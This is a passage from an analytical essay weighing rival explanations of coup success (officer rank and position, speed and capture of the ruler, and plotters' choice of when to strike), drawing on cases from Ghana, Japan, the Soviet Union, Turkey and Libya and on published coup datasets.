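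| Level in Singh's book | Case | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1975 | Ignatius Acheampong, already head of state | Succeeded |
| Top | 1978 | Lieutenant General Frederick Akuffo | Succeeded |
| Middle | April 1967 | Lieutenant Samuel Arthur | Failed |
| Middle | January 1972 | Colonel Ignatius Acheampong | Succeeded |
| Bottom | May 1979 | Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings | Failed |
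| Bottom | June 1979 | Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings | Succeeded |
| Bottom | December 1981 | Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings | Succeeded |

The outcomes don't follow the worldwide pattern, since plotters from the bottom ranks succeeded in two of three attempts and those from the middle in one of two. There are too few cases for that to mean much, but they are useful for showing how plotters at each level went about their coups.

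In 1975 Acheampong, who already ruled Ghana, purged mid-ranking officers and concentrated power in his own hands. This shows how thoroughly a ruler can rearrange an army through ordinary orders. But Rabinowitz objects in The Strategy Bridge that nearly all autocrats do the same and that scholars do not usually count such a self-coup as a coup. The case therefore cannot be used to estimate the odds of a coup from the top.

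The 1978 case was a real coup, in which Acheampong's colleagues replaced him with Akuffo, a member of his government who promised elections. It is less clear that senior officers started it. *The third Ghana coup, 1978* attributes Acheampong's arrest to a group of younger officers, although Akuffo became head of state. If that is right, the younger officers may have needed a general to make the result acceptable to the army. This would fit Singh's theory, but it would also make the coup a doubtful example of one led by generals.

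Acheampong had come to power in January 1972, when as a colonel he overthrew the elected government of Kofi Busia. His career shows both methods. To carry out the coup he had to win over an army that he did not command, but by the purge of 1975 he was head of state and could simply give it orders.

The attempt of April 1967 shows how much a plotter of low rank can achieve with a broadcast. Arthur's men, from an armoured reconnaissance squadron at Ho in the east of the country, drove through the night to the capital, Accra, past guarded bridges and police posts. Nobody stopped them. Their column looked as if it was under orders, so Arthur, a lieutenant, had the benefit of a superior's authority for that night. The head of the ruling council later explained that the police knew of an official exercise and so had no reason to report the movement. He added that one has to trust officers. A commentator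 in The Legon Observer (1967) scorned this explanation because the leaders of the previous year's coup had disguised their own advance as an exercise, and one of them had described the trick in a book.

Arthur's announcement went out at 6 a.m. The national students' union had printed leaflets against the coup by 8 a.m., but The Legon Observer reported that most Ghanaians did not take sides until 10 a.m., when a captain from the same squadron announced that the coup had failed. Singh thinks the coup nearly succeeded because the confusion discouraged high-ranking officers from opposing it.

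The journalist Cameron Duodu described the end of the coup half a century later, in an account that EAUMF's *Coup plotters Lts. Arthur and Yeboah executed at Teshie Range* adapts. After the broadcast, Arthur drove to his girlfriend's house in an armoured car to ask whether she had recognised his voice. He then went to the army's main camp, where officers had gathered in the mess, and one of them told him they were waiting for his instructions. As he started to walk in with his sub-machine gun, someone politely reminded him that one did not enter the mess armed. He put the gun down and went in, and the officers arrested him. The story may have been embellished over the years, but it illustrates well that a lieutenant lacks a general's expectation that other officers will follow his rules.

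In The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh uses this case to support his theory. Mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. Singh could plausibly reply that the officers hesitated for hours and acted only once they could see that the man claiming to run the country was a lone lieutenant. But if we say the leader later lost credibility whenever a coup fails after a successful broadcast, the theory will fit any result.

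It is also strange that Singh counts this coup among those from the middle, since lieutenants are usually placed at the bottom. He probably looked at what the plotters commanded and how they proceeded. Arthur led an armoured unit and relied on a broadcast, as a major or colonel would have done. If he did, Singh's levels partly measure position instead of rank, which suits his argument. But if using a broadcaster helps to place a coup in the middle group, then it is partly true by definition that plotters in the middle use broadcasters.

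Force played a larger part in the coups that Rawlings led. During one of them, a major named Abubakar Sulemana sprained his ankle jumping out of a window to escape being shot, according to Good Authority's retelling of Singh's book. Rawlings's first attempt, in May 1979, failed, and he was put on trial. On 4 June other soldiers freed him and overthrew Akuffo's government. By then the army knew who he was, which is rarely true of a junior officer. By his third attempt, on 31 December 1981, he had already governed Ghana for a short time, according to Pellow's *Accra Agonistes*. He was a flight lieutenant in all three attempts, but his reputation gave him far more influence in the last than in the first.

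### Evidence from outside Ghana

Singh's worldwide statistics support his theory only indirectly. As Sutton points out, they rely on correlations of coup success with the leaders' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups. Both correlations have other possible explanations. High-ranking officers, for example, may win because they command more soldiers and weapons, in which case the battle view would be right.

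Comparing CAM with Coup Leaders gives some evidence against that reading, since generals outside the political elite seem to have had no advantage over lower ranks. If firepower explained the advantage of high rank, these generals should have done better, unless most of them had desk jobs. The finding also counts against a crude version of Singh's theory, in which a general's uniform is enough to persuade people. It fits better with a version in which officers believe a plotter because of his post, from which they can infer whom he has been talking to and whose obedience he can count on.

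Singh wanted to test the effect of the media directly but lacked the data. Eschenauer-Engler tested it in her 2023 dissertation, using 213 military coup attempts against autocracies between 1965 and 2010, of which 103 succeeded. She measured government censorship in the year before each attempt with ratings from Varieties of Democracy, which collects experts' assessments of political systems. Her model estimated the chances of an attempt and of its success together, and controlled for national income, the level of democracy, the Cold War, protests, military rule and spending per soldier.

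Heavier censorship was associated with fewer coup attempts and a lower success rate. This is consistent with Singh's view that control of information matters, but it contradicts his guess that a state monopoly on broadcasting would help plotters because they would have only one broadcaster to capture. Eschenauer-Engler argues that a government with long practice in controlling the news is better able to keep or regain control of it during a coup.

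Her most interesting result comes from separating coups that aim to change the whole regime from those that replace only the leader. The table gives the effect of censorship on success in her fullest model. A negative number means more censorship goes with less success.

| Aim of the coup | Coups in the model | Effect of censorship | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the regime | 124 | −0.392 | 0.101 |
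| Replace only the leader | 86 | −0.003 | 0.110 |

The difference between the two effects is about 2.6 times its standard error if one treats the groups as independent, so it is probably not due to chance. Plotters who want to replace only the leader are usually members of the ruling group. They can win over the people they need in private, so newspaper censorship doesn't hinder them. Plotters from outside the group have to persuade the rest of the army in public. The difference fits Singh's account of how coups from the top and the middle work.

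The test has limits. Eschenauer-Engler sorted these coups by their aims, not their leaders' rank or post, and a senior officer can also try to overthrow a regime. Her results also depend somewhat on which rating of the media she used. When she used a rating of media bias against the opposition, the effect on regime-change coups remained, but the effect on military coups as a whole lost statistical significance. When she used a rating of how often the media criticised the government, even the effect on regime-change coups was not statistically significant. Governments that censor heavily may also have better secret police, who could defeat coups regardless of the media. She found the same overall pattern after allowing for army size and the number of rival armed forces, but neither measures the secret police.

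### Orbach's objections

Orbach broadly accepts Singh's theory but thinks some of his conclusions need revision. One reason is that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the eighth is the Soviet coup of 1991, so the theory may describe African conditions rather than coups in general. In Singh's defence, using a single country let him compare all three levels within one army over 14 years, so national differences cannot explain what he found.

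Officers elsewhere may think differently. In *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, Anderson (2016) argues that one must understand a society before applying game theory to it. He contrasts countries where bloodless coups are routine with Chile, where Pinochet's coup in 1973 broke with an established democratic tradition. In the worked example, a commander's starting expectation may be 0.3 or higher where coups are routine, but near zero where they are almost unthinkable. In the second case, a general would need far more than a confident announcement.

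The older cases that Orbach knows best fit Singh's argument on several points, although Orbach objects that the sample starts in 1950. In the early 1930s the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking Japanese officers, twice plotted to seize power. They planned to massacre political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. Both times they gave up when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. During the German plot of July 1944, many officers at first believed that the whole army had joined the conspirators. Support for the plot collapsed after the conspirators failed to take the radio stations and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on air that Hitler was alive.

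Orbach's objection about ideology is harder to answer. Singh concludes that ideology doesn't matter once a coup has begun and that civilians hardly matter either. Yet in 1944 both the conspirators and their enemies believed that German soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, however badly the war was going. That belief came from years of Nazi indoctrination, and it limited what any plotter could make the army expect. Writing about Ghana in The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz raises the related point that plotters may be able to broadcast a convincing message only when the government is already unpopular. Singh did not examine the failed coups against Rawlings in the early 1980s, when he arguably had popular support.

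Orbach's strongest case is the revolt in Tokyo in February 1936. The junior officers who led it began by murdering several political and military leaders, but then became timid, almost paralysed, whenever they met a senior officer. On the first day the army's leadership seemed divided, and the generals who sympathised with the rebels held better posts than those who opposed them. Some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win.

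Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down. He told his generals that if they did not act, he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. He rarely intervened in government, but when he did, his word was final, and even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. The rebels' senior allies abandoned them. The army took three days to end the revolt only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo. The rebels did not fight to the finish, even though they probably faced a firing squad.

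Singh could reply that the emperor won the way the king of Spain did in 1981. Every officer knew that the others would obey the emperor, so once he gave his order, each of them knew which side would win. Orbach treats the emperor as a civilian, but Japan's constitution made him supreme commander of the armed forces, and no one in the country ranked above him. On this reading, the rebels lost to someone who could convince officers that his side would win more easily than any general could.

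The reply works only because Japanese officers shared an ideological belief about the emperor. If a Japanese commander in the worked example had counted defying the emperor as a loss of 5 or more, he would have refused to join the rebels even if he had been certain they would win. Singh seems right that ordinary political sympathies count for little when a wrong choice can be fatal, but his claim that ideology doesn't matter is too strong. Some beliefs outweigh the fear of losing, and a belief that the whole army shares can determine whose announcement everyone will obey.

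## The case that execution decides

The rebels in Tokyo took the centre of the city within hours, then waited for their seniors to decide. For anyone who thinks of a coup as an operation, that wait is enough to explain why they lost. In *Coup d'État*, first published in 1968, the military strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) argues that plotters win by acting faster than their opponents can react, and that every pause gives the advantage back to those opponents. He wrote the book as a handbook for plotters, but he says his real subject was how politics worked in newly independent states.

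### Turning the state against its rulers

The theory starts from the modern state, in which civil servants, police and soldiers work for the state rather than personally for the ruler. They work in hierarchies and usually carry out orders that come from the right office in the right form. Luttwak compares this to a machine. He defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to remove the government from control of the rest.

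The comparison leads Luttwak to a view of rank very different from Singh's. Where family, tribe or party ties officials to the ruler, only insiders such as the commander of the palace guard can remove him. Elsewhere the plotters can come from outside the government, as long as they are inside the state, so Luttwak calls the coup "a much more democratic affair" than a palace revolution. The plotters need only brief control of some offices whose orders other people obey. Lieutenant Arthur's unopposed drive to Accra in 1967 is a small example.

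The theory applies only to some countries. In the most advanced states, officials have firm ideas about which orders are proper. Luttwak thinks that plotters could carry out a coup in Britain, but that the public and the bureaucracy would soon restore a legitimate government. The country must also have a centre worth seizing. In the Congo in 1960 and 1961, most provinces behaved as if they were independent, so a coup in the capital would have won only a small part of the country.

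Speed matters because the plotters are weaker than the government they attack. Some of the forces that could stop them need time to gather and move, and others could act at once but prefer to see who is winning. A fast coup is over before either group acts. Anonymity also delays opposition, because politicians who don't know who is behind a coup may hope it is their own friends. If the coup stalls, people find out whose it is, its enemies unite, and resistance in one place encourages resistance in others. Luttwak adds that the plotters' main achievement comes before the visible arrests and captured buildings, when they make sure that much of the army will stand aside.

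Singh's label for this, the battle view, exaggerates how much he and Luttwak differ. Luttwak describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and says that coups rarely succeed when plotters use them much. His "wait and see" forces are Singh's undecided commanders. The two writers disagree about why those commanders don't resist. Singh attributes it to the plotters' credibility, while Luttwak says the coup is over before the commanders have to choose. Singh's theory therefore gives a slow coup by the heads of the security services better odds than Luttwak's does, and a quick coup by an unknown captain worse odds.

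### What Luttwak revised

In the 2016 edition, Luttwak withdrew some of his original advice about broadcasting. He writes that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country may have a dozen stations and social media have made all broadcasting less important. He thinks coups are otherwise essentially unchanged. In Singh's account, colonels and majors depend on broadcasting most, so if Luttwak is right about it, the change probably hurts them more than generals.

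The new edition also describes how governments have learned to protect themselves by keeping several armed forces that don't answer to one another and by spying on their own officers. Syria had five competing intelligence services even before its civil war. South Korea, by contrast, merged three military security agencies into one in 1977 at the urging of the United States. Two years later, after the assassination of President Park Chung Hee, the head of the merged agency, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to take power. He was a two-star general, and he bypassed all the three-star and four-star officers above him. Luttwak says this could not have happened if the three agencies had still been rivals. The case also supports the view that position decides coups, because Chun's post gave him far more power than his rank did.

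Better defences should have made coups harder to carry out, and the lists in Luttwak's appendix seem to support this. In them, 86 of 133 coups succeeded between 1946 and 1965 (65%), but only 106 of 262 between 1981 and 2010 (40%). Other data don't show the same decline. Powell and Thyne list 12 successes and 6 failures from 2003 to 2010, while Luttwak lists 11 successes and 14 failures from 2006 to 2010 alone, so part of the decline may come from which failed attempts he chose to include.

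Another of Luttwak's tables fits poorly with the view that execution matters most. Army factions succeeded in 203 of 466 attempts (44%), but presidents, prime ministers and members of royal families succeeded in 13 of 16 (81%). The second group is tiny and includes self-coups. The table also totals 641 coups, while another table in the same appendix totals 616. Still, Luttwak's figures, like those of Singh and CAM, show higher success rates for higher-ranking plotters.

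### Capturing the ruler

Researchers can't easily measure speed or secrecy across hundreds of coups, but they can often find out whether the plotters caught the ruler. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) tests whether catching the ruler affects whether a coup succeeds. Luttwak's handbook treats the ruler as the most important target. A captured president can't rally his supporters or call for troops, and the plotters can show him to the country. In Mali in August 2020, soldiers seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta and made him resign on television, where he asked viewers whether he really had a choice.

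Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. He took them from Powell and Thyne's list after removing some self-coups, and used news reports, biographies and histories to establish what happened to each ruler. A ruler counts as captured if the plotters detained him at any point, even if he later escaped, or killed him in custody. A ruler besieged in his palace does not count as captured. Matthews judged success by the usual seven-day test, which does not require the ruler's capture.

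He then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the others stay the same. Besides capture, his fuller models include whether a general led the coup, whether the country was a democracy, its income and growth, the size and funding of its army, any recent revolution, the time since its last coup, and the Cold War. The table gives the chances he estimated.

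| Outcome | Circumstances | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Coup succeeds | Ruler not captured | 25% |
| Coup succeeds | Ruler captured | 84% |
| Ruler captured | No presidential guard | 56% |
| Ruler captured | Presidential guard | 28% |
| Ruler captured in a coup led by a general | No presidential guard | 69% |
| Ruler captured in a coup led by a general | Presidential guard | 39% |

The odds that a coup succeeds are about 1 to 3 when the ruler stays free and about 5 to 1 when the plotters catch him. This roughly sixteenfold difference is larger than most findings about coups.

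Matthews defines a presidential guard as a small elite force that protects the ruler and takes its orders from outside the army, and compares two coup attempts to show what a guard can do. In November 1960 a colonel and a lieutenant colonel led rebels against President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam. They seized broadcasting stations and the army's headquarters, but Diem's guard held the palace until loyal divisions reached Saigon. In August 1975 junior officers in Bangladesh sent two battalions into the capital and killed President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman at his home. Mujib had built up a militia of 30,000 to balance the army, but he had no presidential guard. The junior officers succeeded where the colonels failed, the reverse of what rank would predict.

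The table also allows a rough estimate of how much a guard lowers a coup's chance of success, if capture really causes success and guards work only by preventing capture:

- Without a guard: 0.556 × 0.84 + 0.444 × 0.252 = 0.58
- With a guard: 0.281 × 0.84 + 0.719 × 0.252 = 0.42

On these assumptions, a guard reduces the chance of success from 58% to 42%. This 16-point drop is substantial, but much smaller than the 59-point gap between coups that catch the ruler and coups that don't.

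The first assumption is doubtful, because a coup that is already winning makes the ruler easier to catch. A president whose ministers and soldiers have deserted him can do little to resist arrest. Matthews counts an arrest in the last hour of a coup the same as one in the first, so some of the captures he counts probably resulted from victory. To show that capture causes success, one would need to know when each ruler was caught and what the rest of the army was doing at the time.

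Selection could also distort the estimate for guards. Plotters who expect a strong guard to stop them may never strike, so the attempts on record against guarded rulers may be unusually well prepared or desperate. Matthews tried to allow for this with a model that first estimates whether a coup is attempted. He also controlled for year and country and tried a different list of coups. His main results held in nearly all of these versions.

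His sample is smaller than expected. Powell and Thyne had already listed 457 attempts by 2010, and he removed too few self-coups to explain the difference. But his overall success rate is almost exactly theirs, so the missing coups don't seem to be mostly failures or mostly successes.

### How much capture depends on position

Those who think position decides coups can reasonably object to these results that capturing the ruler may itself depend on position. Someone who works near the ruler can find out where he will be and may be able to reach him without a fight. Matthews himself finds that generals capture the ruler far more often than other plotters do. If capture is one of the ways a high post helps, then comparing captured and uncaptured rulers will count some of the effect of position as an effect of execution.

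Guard commanders are the extreme case. In Niger in 2023, General Tchiani's presidential guard detained President Bazoum, the man it was supposed to protect. Matthews excludes coups in which the guard took part from his estimate of how well guards protect rulers, but includes them in his estimate of how much capturing the ruler helps a coup. The second estimate therefore includes plotters who needed little skill to make the arrest.

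For the same reason, his 59-point gap doesn't show that execution matters more than rank, even though it is larger than the 47-point gap between elite and combat officers in CAM. Capture happens during the coup, close to the result, so it can be the better predictor even if rank affects whether it happens. Similarly, the half-time score predicts the result of a football match better than the clubs' budgets do, but a richer club is more likely to be ahead at half-time.

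Controlling for whether a general led the coup removes only part of the problem, because it doesn't distinguish a colonel on the ruling junta from one in a distant garrison, or a chief of staff from a general with no political post. Matthews uses De Bruin's ranks, which often don't match political position, as the comparison with CAM showed.

The control for rank is also hard to interpret. Matthews treats a general's leadership as a rough sign of a good plan, because generals know the regime's weaknesses and can coordinate many units. Singh treats it as a sign that other officers will believe the plotters. Both could be right, in which case we can't tell from the regression whether generals' advantage comes from planning or credibility.

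Even so, capturing the ruler predicts success after controlling for whether a general led the coup, which suggests that what plotters do on the day matters among leaders of similar rank. Coups led by generals also succeed more often after controlling for capture, so generals have some advantage besides reaching the ruler.

Nigeria's coup of January 1966 shows how plotters can kill a country's rulers and still not take power. Young officers killed the prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, and Ahmadu Bello, who ruled the Northern Region and dominated the federation. Luttwak says they were overextended because they had to devote as much effort to Bello's capital as to the federal one. Major General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, the army's senior officer, then took power with the help of the police and the bureaucracy. The rest of the state would accept him, but not the young officers, as the new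 ruler.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The plotters who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea, but the coup still collapsed within three days.

Singh explains the failure as a lost contest over expectations. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the junta had far more force than its main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were abandoning them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and they cancelled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

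The Strategy Bridge describes this chapter of Singh's book as compelling because the case looks like such poor support for his theory. His own statistics show that coups from the top usually succeed, and Rabinowitz writes that all the high-level officers supported this one. That slightly overstates the support, since the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup. But most of the leadership sided with the plotters, so Singh has to explain how they lost the advantage that his theory says senior men should have. He argues that a high post makes a claim of victory easier to believe only while the people making it appear to be winning.

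The other explanation is that the plotters hesitated and made mistakes. They did not arrest Yeltsin on the first morning. He reached the parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced them. That evening Vice-President Gennady Yanayev appeared at a televised press conference with visibly trembling hands. The plotters took two days to prepare the attack and then called it off. In Luttwak's terms, they gave people plenty of time to wait and see what would happen.

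The cancelled attack fits both explanations, because a frightened junta and an incompetent one might both have called it off. The failure to arrest Yeltsin is more informative because it came before his campaign of persuasion began, so the campaign can't have caused it. The plotters seem to have made a serious error first and then lost the contest over expectations that the error made possible. But the error alone doesn't explain why a politician with few troops could stop an army, so something like Singh's account is still needed.

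Nobody knows whether the soldiers would have attacked the parliament if ordered to. If they would have obeyed, the plotters lost because they wrongly believed the soldiers would refuse. If they would have refused, the plotters had less control of the army than their titles suggested, and acting faster might only have revealed this sooner.

Yeltsin was an insider too. Voters had elected him president of the largest Soviet republic only two months earlier, which gave him a claim to authority that no member of the junta had. The case is good evidence that holding high office and capturing the leader don't guarantee success, and it fits Luttwak's warning about slow coups. But it is weaker evidence that position doesn't matter, because the winner also had a strong position.

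### Turkey, July 2016

On 15 July 2016, factions of the Turkish military sent tanks and troops into Istanbul, Ankara and other large cities. They took over the state broadcaster, TRT, and had their announcement read on air. The Strategy Bridge, which questions how much control of the media can achieve, points out that the plotters also entered the offices of the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. By the next morning the coup had clearly failed.

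Orbach says the plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt did just what Singh would have recommended. But they did not catch or kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is somewhat dated and that his dismissal of street protest should be reconsidered. Luttwak's revised passage on the radio station, also published in 2016, describes the plotters' problem well.

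Those who stress execution see the failure to capture Erdoğan as the decisive mistake. He had left his holiday hotel by the time soldiers came for him. If they had arrived earlier, he could not have called people into the streets, and undecided officers would have had less reason to think the government would survive.

Those who stress position can point to the commanders who did not join. The chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, refused, and the plotters held him captive. The heads of the army, navy and air force did not join either. Some of the plotters were generals, but none could speak for the armed forces as a whole. Their announcement claimed to do so, but any officer who knew his own commander had stayed out had good reason to disbelieve it.

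Both explanations predict failure, so the outcome doesn't help to choose between them. A coup in which the plotters had either caught the president or won over the top commanders, but not both, would have been a much better test.

People also disagree about how well the plotters had prepared. An essay in Small Wars Journal discusses the claim that Erdoğan's government staged the coup to strengthen his power. Proponents cite the lack of a detailed operational plan, the participants' apparently self-defeating behaviour and the immediate mass purges. The first two points are weak evidence, because plotters have good reason not to leave a detailed plan behind and the losers of a coup nearly always look foolish afterwards. The dispute illustrates why nobody has scored the quality of coup plans, since one observer can see a bad plan where another sees no real plot at all.

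Orbach expects planning to matter more in future. He argues that neither side in a modern country can silence the other, so plotters will need allies in the media long before they strike and will have to persuade people that the government's news is false. In Niger and Gabon in 2023, however, officers still announced their coups on national television and won. They had already detained the presidents, and each coup's leader commanded the presidential guard. A broadcast may still work well for plotters who have detained the ruler and whose leader holds a post that makes their claim believable.

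### Libya, September 1969

Luttwak's theory best fits cases like Libya. On 1 September 1969, Captain Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the monarchy with very little violence. Luttwak lists the plotters as "elements from three services", so Gaddafi's group had evidently found support beyond a single unit.

The new rulers also stayed anonymous at first, waiting about a week to name Gaddafi as commander-in-chief and longer to name the rest of the ruling council. This may have made up for his low rank. In the earlier worked example, the neutral commander will join if a claim of victory is at least 2.3 times likelier to be made when it is true than when it is false. That ratio was 1.5 for a captain and 6 for a general. If the commander doesn't know who is speaking, the ratio lies between the two, and it can easily exceed 2.3 if he suspects that generals are involved, so a little-known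 captain may do better by not giving his name.

The Libyan plotters, however, faced very weak opposition. King Idris was almost 80 and was in Turkey for medical treatment. Many people expected armed resistance in Cyrenaica, his home region, but none came. Because the king was abroad, the plotters could succeed without capturing him or getting past his guards. Matthews excludes coups against absent rulers from his analysis of guards for this reason.

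Planning may have helped the plotters, who needed some organisation to act in several places at once and may have deliberately chosen to strike while the king was abroad. But no plan could have ensured that so few people would fight for the monarchy. The plotters might have succeeded with a much clumsier plan, and might have failed with a careful one if the king had been at home with a loyal army.

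The years after the coup give a little more evidence about the group's cohesion. According to Timoneda, Gaddafi at first governed as chairman of a council of 12 officers whose membership hardly changed until the mid-1970s. He handed the post of prime minister to another member, Major Jallud, in 1972 and gave up his last administrative duties in 1974. Groups that seize power often fall out quickly, so these men had probably worked well together before the coup too, though that doesn't show how good their plan was.

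Gaddafi's success is also weak evidence of the odds for captains in general. Historians write about him because he won and then ruled for four decades. In the Coup Leaders data, nearly two thirds of the coups led by officers below the top rank failed, and most of the men who led them are forgotten.

### Weighing execution against position

Position is a useful guide to whether a coup succeeds. Predicting success for every elite officer in the CAM data and failure for every combat officer gives the right result for 349 of the 477 coups, or 73%, compared with 52% for predicting that every coup fails. In the 128 coups that position gets wrong, something else decided the result, such as execution, the strength of the government or luck.

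Morocco in August 1972 would have been one of his losing bets. General Mohammad Oufkir was the defence minister and the most powerful man in the kingdom after King Hassan II. Air force jets, reportedly on his orders, fired on the king's airliner at close range. They aimed badly, the airliner landed safely, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. Luttwak reports with some embarrassment that searchers found a heavily annotated copy of his own book on Oufkir's desk. Oufkir and Chun Doo Hwan both held powerful security posts, so something else must explain why Chun succeeded and Oufkir failed. But a few better shots might have made Oufkir's plan look brilliant, and it is hard to say whether the pilots' poor aim was bad execution or bad luck.

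The 128 wrong bets can't measure how much execution matters, even ignoring luck, because some of the 349 correct ones may also have depended on execution. A defence minister may win because other officers believe him, or because his post lets him prepare a better plan and reach the president first. CAM counts both as successes for elite officers.

Researchers could learn more by combining Matthews's record of captured rulers with CAM's record of who led each coup. If combat officers who caught the ruler succeeded as often as elite officers who did, much of the advantage of high position would probably come from access to the ruler. If they still failed more often, something else about position, perhaps credibility, would have to explain the difference. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The existing evidence suggests that execution matters among plotters of similar rank, but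 it doesn't show how much execution matters compared with position.

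## The case that the rates reflect who chooses to strike

Generals may win more often because they are choosier about when to strike. A general who already has power and a good income can wait for a near-certain chance, while a captain may gamble on a poor one. Generals would then have the better record even if their rank gave them no help once the coup began. This would be a selection effect, a pattern caused by which plots people launch and record rather than by what makes a launched plot succeed.

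*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), a working paper, builds a formal model of coups on this idea. In the model, plotters watch their prospects and move at the first moment that justifies the risk of hanging, so the coups on record are not a random sample of all possible plots. The success rate therefore reflects the plotters' own risks and rewards, not the strength of the governments they attack. Capozza argues that this is why about half of coups succeed, and why that share has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. The model shows what would follow if plotters reasoned this way, but it doesn't show that they do.

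### When a coup is worth the risk

In a simplified version of this rule, a plotter gains *g* if his coup succeeds, loses *c* if it fails, and gets nothing if he stays quiet. If the chance of success is *p*, striking is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when *p* is above *c*/(*g* + *c*), so he strikes once his chance rises above that level.

For a general who heads the army, becoming president is a modest promotion, so let *g* be 1. Failure means prison or death, so let *c* be 3. He strikes only if his chance of success is at least 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. A captain faces the same punishment but would gain much more by becoming president, so let his *g* be 7. He strikes if his chance is at least 3/(7 + 3), or 0.30.

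Suppose that a plot has the same chance of success whoever leads it, and that this chance rises and falls with the president's popularity, his travels and the mood of the garrisons. Captains strike when it reaches 30%, and generals wait until it reaches 75%. Over many coups, captains would succeed 30% of the time and generals 75%. That 45-point gap is close to the 47-point gap between combat and elite officers in CAM, but a captain who waited for the same moment as a general would do just as well.

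If plotters follow the rule exactly, success rates can't show whether rank helps, and the number of attempts is better evidence. For example, if a general's name added 20 percentage points to any plot's chance of success, generals would reach 75% sooner, strike sooner and attempt more coups, but they would still win 75% of them.

The numbers in the example were chosen to fit CAM. To match CAM's actual rates, elite officers would need a gain from success about 0.3 times their loss from failure, and combat officers a gain about 2.4 times their loss, a ratio eight times as large. Nobody has measured these gains and losses. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, uses the same rule but considers both quantities too intangible to measure, and treats them as roughly equal. Losses probably don't differ much by rank, since Lieutenant Arthur was executed in Ghana and General Oufkir died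 on the day his coup failed, so the difference would have to come mostly from the gains. A much larger gain is plausible for an unknown captain, but less so for the generals without political posts whom CAM counts as combat officers.

The result also depends on plotters being able to wait and watch. Suppose instead that each plotter gets a single opportunity to take or refuse, with a chance of success equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The general accepts chances above 75% and wins 87.5% of the time. The captain accepts chances above 30% and wins 65% of the time. Their thresholds are still 45 points apart, but their success rates differ by only 22.5 points.

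Plotters must also judge their odds correctly, and some clearly don't. A captain knows little about distant garrisons, so his estimates will be less accurate than a general's, and the captains who strike will often be those who overestimated their chances. They could win only 30% of the time without meaning to accept such poor odds. This would still be a selection effect, but it would result from captains' limited knowledge rather than from what they stand to gain.

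### Arms, command and proximity

Capozza models a coup as a coordination problem among members of the elite. He calls their influence on the outcome pivotal weight, and it comes from arms, command and proximity. A minister who can order a battalion to stand down has some, and so does a bodyguard outside the president's bedroom. In the model, extra people have "zero marginal product", so adding another thousand to the crowd does not raise a plot's chance of success.

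Two of these three ingredients, command and proximity, are aspects of position. Capozza's theory therefore implies that position still matters, because it helps determine which plots become promising enough to launch.

He also claims that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. This fits palace insiders, who command no soldiers, better than captains, who command few and usually lose. In Luttwak's table, presidents, prime ministers and members of royal families succeeded far more often than army factions did. The launch rule could explain the insiders' higher success rate. A crown prince will probably inherit the throne anyway, so a coup gains him only a few extra years in power, and he should wait until he is almost certain to win.

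The Coup Leaders data fit the claim less well, because civilians did better than captains and colonels but probably worse than generals. If having few weapons is associated with success, the association seems to hold only for people already close to the ruler.

The claim that numbers add nothing is also doubtful. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses the Cline Center's data, which mark some coups as having popular support. It counts coup-years, or years in which a country had at least one coup event. A coup succeeded in 71 (87%) of the 82 coup-years marked as popular, compared with 55% of the 559 marked as neither popular nor conspiratorial. All 22 coups that Koehler and Albrecht found during mass uprisings also succeeded. Crowds may gather because a coup is already winning, which would explain some of the difference. Capozza could also say that crowds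 matter only through their effect on people with weapons. But if an uprising suddenly lifts a plot's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9, that chance is now far higher than the plotters would have needed to strike, so we can infer little about their risks and rewards from the success rate of such coups.

### Why so few captains strike

Junior officers led only 14% of the attempts in Coup Leaders, while senior officers led 46%. If captains would settle for a 30% chance of success and generals demanded 75%, captains should lead far more coups than generals, especially since there are many more captains.

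A division of 10,000 soldiers has one commanding general and, at about 150 soldiers per company, some 65 captains commanding companies. If generals lead three times as many coups as junior officers, a commanding general is roughly 200 times as likely to lead one as a company captain. The true ratio depends on how many generals hold desk jobs, but even 40 times would be a striking difference.

The most natural explanation is that captains' plots seldom reach even a 30% chance of success, because captains lack a general's authority and access. If so, rank or position has a large effect, but it shows up mainly in how often people strike rather than in how often they win.

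Captains may also be less interested in ruling, or may expect a general to take power if their coup succeeds, as happened in Nigeria in 1966. Either would make them strike less often without making their plots less likely to succeed. The small number of junior coups is therefore good evidence that rank affects more than the stakes, but it can't show how large that additional effect is.

### Generals who cannot wait

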